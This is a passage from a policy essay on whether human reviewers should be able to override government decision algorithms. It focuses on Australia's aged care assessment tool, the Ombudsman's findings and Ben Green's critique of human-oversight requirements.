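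The procedure takes about an hour for most refusals and perhaps two when the answers differ, so 30 requests would take the pool at most 60 hours a year. No published trial appears to have tested all these steps together. A pool that can adopt only some of them should start with steps 2 to 4, because an adjuster who has not read the records has little basis for disagreeing with the software.

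## Should the reviewer have the last word?

The procedure for Dolan's claim leaves the decision to people, whereas Australia uses algorithms to decide the funding and priority of older people who need care at home. Since November 2025, an assessor has interviewed each applicant, usually at home, and entered the answers in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the applicant's funding level and another sets their priority in the queue. A second person, the delegate, signs off on the result, but neither the assessor nor the delegate may change it, even if both think it is clinically wrong.

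Support at Home, the programme that pays for the care, has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, being placed one level too high or too low can change a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. If care cost A$100 an hour, that would be one to four hours of help a week.

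Early guidance promised assessors an override function, according to HelloCare (2026), but the government decided to remove it in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, a Senate inquiry heard (The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*). Sam Rae, the aged care minister, explained why in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026). He said that people carry out the clinical assessment and only the application of the rules is automated. The rules "have to be the same for everyone", he said, and this makes the system fair and consistent and has shortened waits. The median wait for an assessment is now under a month, down from ten months at its worst.

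The delegate's signature is therefore a clear case of nominal review, at least when the assessor's entries are correct.

### What the Ombudsman found

In a report on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries produce a result, and Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". The department had also failed to comply with two Robodebt Royal Commission recommendations, one on explaining automated decisions and letting people challenge them, and one on having a body to audit them.

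The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results.

He said that many outcomes were inappropriate, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. But his investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often people received a wrong one.

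The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the funding algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The designers also had little evidence about outcomes. Ideally, they would have studied which services helped people with different needs, but Hindustan Times reports no public evidence that anyone did. Instead, experts estimated how much support people with each pattern of answers would need.

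The tool combines 11 assessment instruments, and their errors add up. If each gave a wrong score to 3 people in 100, and the errors were unrelated, about 28 in 100 would have at least one wrong score. Many of those errors would be too small to change the funding level.

Review figures cannot supply the missing evidence. Rae said that only half a percent of people sought a review after 260,000 assessments between September and March, which is about 1,300 people. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 results and changed or set aside 132, while people withdrew another 215 requests and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed or set aside 59 percent of the results they ruled on. But as with Medicare appeals, the people who ask for a review are not a random sample, and many applicants do not know how the algorithm reached their result.

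Anderson recommended changing the law to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

Rae had announced that process in July, under pressure from the Senate. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reported that the Senate had passed an opposition bill to restore the override, although the government voted against it. Under Rae's alternative, a delegate who thinks the rules have failed a person could refer the case to the department's most senior official, who could change the result. Anderson doubts this is enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

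On 16 October the government announced a stronger review route for certain decisions, according to SocialMag (2026). EconoTimes reports that the government expects a route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It also reports that an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. A Senate committee has called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms (HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*).

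### The case for limiting discretion

An override power can lead to unequal treatment. Suppose two women in different towns have the same needs, which call for level 5, but the algorithm puts both at level 4. One woman's assessor raises her to level 5, but the other's never overrides the algorithm, so only the first woman gets the right amount.

Equality alone is a weak reason to keep both women at the wrong level. The argument from equality is stronger if overrides depend on irrelevant factors. Assessors might, for example, more often raise the level of people whose children argue well or who share the assessor's background. The Kentucky bail research found a racial pattern of this kind in judges' overrides.

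Overrides can also add errors, as they did for most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied. This is a particular concern in Australia, where Anderson found that the department had not verified whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. That is a failure of supervision, and it also means nobody can be sure how good the assessors' overrides would be.

The last argument is about money and time. If assessors raised 500 of every 10,000 people by one level, it would cost an extra A$2.65 million to A$10 million a year, enough to fund roughly 250 to 930 people at level 1. An opponent of the Senate bill told Aged Care Insite that the bill would risk "undermining fairness and, importantly, slowing access". But a shortage of money is no reason to score a person's needs too low. The government can ration care openly through the queue, where more than 106,000 people were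 waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June.

A ban on overrides also makes the system less consistent than it looks. The rules are the same for everyone, but Rae himself described the collection of clinical data as subjective. Two assessors might reasonably disagree about whether a man needs "some" or "a lot of" help with washing, and the algorithm would turn their disagreement into different funding levels. An assessor who thinks a result is wrong may also be tempted to change an answer, much as Polish counsellors could steer a profile through the answers they ticked. Unlike an override, a slightly exaggerated answer leaves no record for an auditor to check.

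### The case for an override power

The best reason for allowing overrides is that an assessor may know something important that the form does not cover. For example, the form might record that an 84-year-old woman lives with her daughter, but not that the daughter is about to start chemotherapy, which the assessor learned while visiting the woman at home. In the Allegheny and Colorado studies, workers' most useful contributions also seemed to come from information that the score lacked.

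Supporters can also appeal to the principle that an official should consider each case on its merits, which underlies the rule against fettering discretion. The legal rule does not help much here, because it applies to officials who have discretion, and Australian law gives assessors none over these results. But there is still a moral argument that if the government spends an hour or more asking a woman about her life, she can reasonably expect someone to be able to act on her answers.

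She may also want someone who can answer for the result. Her assessor can tell her the funding level but may be unable to explain it and cannot correct it. The department's most senior official will be able to correct it under the new process, but has never met her. One complaint to the Ombudsman came from the family of a mother with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her substantial needs.

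Overrides would also help the department improve the rules. If assessors repeatedly raised the level of people with the same disease, the department would know to check how the rules treat that disease. It has already adjusted for one illness by creating a priority pathway for motor neurone disease, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Minister Butler, doorstop* (2026). Without overrides, it has to rely more on complaints, which Anderson found it used too little to detect faults.

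Referral to a senior official is a compromise. Only a few people use discretion, so decisions should be more consistent, but whether it works depends on the number of referrals. If delegates referred 1 percent of 260,000 assessments over six months, the department would have about 20 new cases every working day. Rae expects a very small number but has conceded that these cases will take longer. The current review process takes 90 days, which is a long wait for someone who cannot get out of bed safely without help.

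The government could also let delegates raise a level but not lower it. An override could then not leave the older person worse off, but it could increase spending. Whether that is worth the cost depends mainly on how often delegates would be right, and the department has not published an estimate of this.

### Green's argument

Supporters of an override generally assume that assessors would notice wrong results and correct them. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, disputes this kind of assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that staff keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. His argument against relying on them runs roughly as follows:

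1. These policies let governments use algorithms on the assumption that people can oversee them, for example by catching errors and correcting bias.
2. Research shows that people mostly cannot do this.
3. The policies therefore make flawed systems look safe, and agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have had to defend.
4. When a tool causes harm, the blame falls on the front-line worker who was supposed to oversee it, and the agency and the vendor escape responsibility.

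The policies do rest on the assumption Green identifies, since none of the laws compared earlier expressly requires an agency to test it.

Green's claim that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms is too strong as a general statement. VA's staff and Allegheny's screeners seem to have corrected many errors, though much of this evidence either appeared after Green's paper or comes from staff who had the original records and long experience. The evidence on the Polish job centres and most of the bail judges supports Green's claim. On this evidence, some reviewers improve decisions and others make them worse, and an agency cannot tell in advance which kind it has.

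Green's argument depends only on that point. An agency that does not know whether its reviewers catch errors should not rely on their presence to conclude that a system is safe.

It is harder to show that oversight policies lead agencies to adopt flawed systems, because we would need to know what the agencies would have done without them. British law offers some support, since an agency that can claim meaningful human involvement avoids extra duties. But Australia's government adopted its aged care algorithm after removing the override, and defended it as consistent. If a requirement for human oversight were repealed, agencies might therefore adopt just as many flawed systems and justify them differently.

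Even so, Rae mentioned the human assessors and the delegate's signature when he defended the system. Anne Ruston, the senator behind the override bill, objected that the government could not tell Australians "a qualified human is in control" when an assessor could not override the result.

### Blame for the nearest person

The idea that blame falls on front-line staff owes much to the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

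One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. She also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. The pilots then made serious mistakes in handling the aircraft, but they had to take over suddenly in confusing conditions, and the automation had left them little practice at flying by hand.

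Australia's aged care assessors are in a similar position. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the health department blamed assessors for inappropriate algorithmic results that it forbade them to correct.

The department is partly right. An assessor who records that a man can walk unaided when he cannot is responsible for the error that follows. But Rae has acknowledged that some results may be wrong for a person even when the assessor's entries are right. The assessor cannot change those results, so on Sterz and colleagues' account she is not responsible for them.

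Giving assessors an override would not necessarily solve this problem and could make it worse. Suppose an assessor could change results but had only five minutes to check each one. If a family complained, the department could truthfully say that she had been free to change the result, whereas under current law it is at least clear that she is not.

Elish's account explains how blame can move but does not measure how often it does. Officials are sometimes blamed too, and the Robodebt Royal Commission criticised ministers and senior officials as well as the system. That took a public inquiry with powers to obtain documents, whereas the person who signed a letter is much easier to find.

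### Green's alternative

Green wants to move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show, with evidence, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that any planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with their approval.

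Under this rule, the Australian department would have had to test the current version of its tool before November 2025. To justify removing the override, it would also have had to show that assessors' changes would do more harm than good. Green's rule would also apply to the Ombudsman's proposal, so anyone who wanted delegates to have the last word would need evidence that they would use it well.

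The department could get such evidence without changing anyone's funding. In 500 assessments, the assessor would write down the level she thinks is right before seeing the algorithm's result. Clinicians would then judge every disagreement without knowing which answer was the algorithm's. Suppose there were 50 disagreements, and the clinicians sided with the assessor in 32 and with the algorithm in 18. Letting assessors decide would then have led to 14 fewer errors than following the algorithm. With so few disagreements, the assessors' true success rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 77 percent, so this would be only fairly good evidence for letting them override the algorithm. If three clinicians each spent an hour on every disagreement, the test would take 150 hours of their time.

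This would measure only what assessors can do when someone asks for their opinion. They might let many of the same errors pass when they have a heavy workload and must explain each override in writing, so the department would need to check again after launch.

### Is review worth having if it doesn't reduce errors?

One reply to Green is that human review has purposes other than accuracy. A person who loses care may want someone to listen, give reasons and take responsibility. Australia's human rights and age discrimination commissioners describe human oversight, transparency and review as essential to protecting older people (Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026)). Someone who makes this reply can accept that reviewers miss most errors and still reject Green's conclusion that the policies fail, because that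 conclusion depends on the assumption that the policies are meant to catch errors.

The reply works for some kinds of review. Suppose Dolan's adjuster phones him, listens to his account, considers it seriously and still refuses the operation. He may think she is wrong, but she has treated him as someone whose account matters. If she had no power to approve the operation, or had signed the letter before she called, the conversation would be a pretence. So the reply supports review only when the reviewer seriously considers the person's account and can still change the result.

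Having a person decide every case for the sake of dignity can also do harm. The reviewers in the hypothetical Milton office added 10 errors per 1,000 recommendations. If those errors were wrongful denials, it would be hard to tell the 10 people that they had lost their benefits so that everyone could have a human decision-maker. An agency might do better to have a person explain the result and hear objections, and to send disputed cases to someone with a good record of resolving them.

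### Could better design rescue oversight?

Another reply is that people may be able to oversee algorithms but fail because agencies give them too little time, hide the original records and punish them for disagreeing. If so, agencies should fix these conditions before they give up on human review.

The reply is right that performance depends on conditions, but the evidence for particular remedies is patchy. For example, some people who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation later gave up a correct answer.

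Green can also accept most of this reply. If good design makes oversight work, an agency that uses good design should be able to show that its oversight works. The policies he criticises do not require this, so an agency can comply with many of them even if the reviewer's job is poorly designed. The reply therefore weakens his pessimism about reviewers but does not undermine his proposal.

### What can a small agency prove?

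The most practical objection is that Green's alternative, requiring proof before adoption, would take too long even if his premises are right. Dolan's pool has 200 back claims a year, so collecting the 6,400 cases needed for the randomised trial described earlier would take 32 years.

Waiting for proof can also hurt people. If a tool would shorten a ten-month queue, applicants wait longer for care while it is being tested. Staff who work without software make mistakes too, so demanding proof only for the tool is one-sided.

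These are good reasons to match the amount of proof required to the size of the agency and the possible harm. Pools could share evidence about a tool they all use. Evidence about oversight transfers less well between pools, because an adjuster with 60 open claims may catch errors that an equally skilled colleague with 150 would miss. Each pool would still need local evidence, such as an audit of all its overrides and a sample of accepted recommendations, which might take a few days a year.

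A pool that cannot afford even that can still use software to sort documents or find pages, and leave adverse decisions to adjusters who read the records, as they did before. The pool would lose some of the promised savings.

The objection is much weaker for a large national agency. Australia's health department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for aged care assessments, according to ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*. The 500 assessments in the test described above are about 0.25% of the assessments completed in 2024–25.
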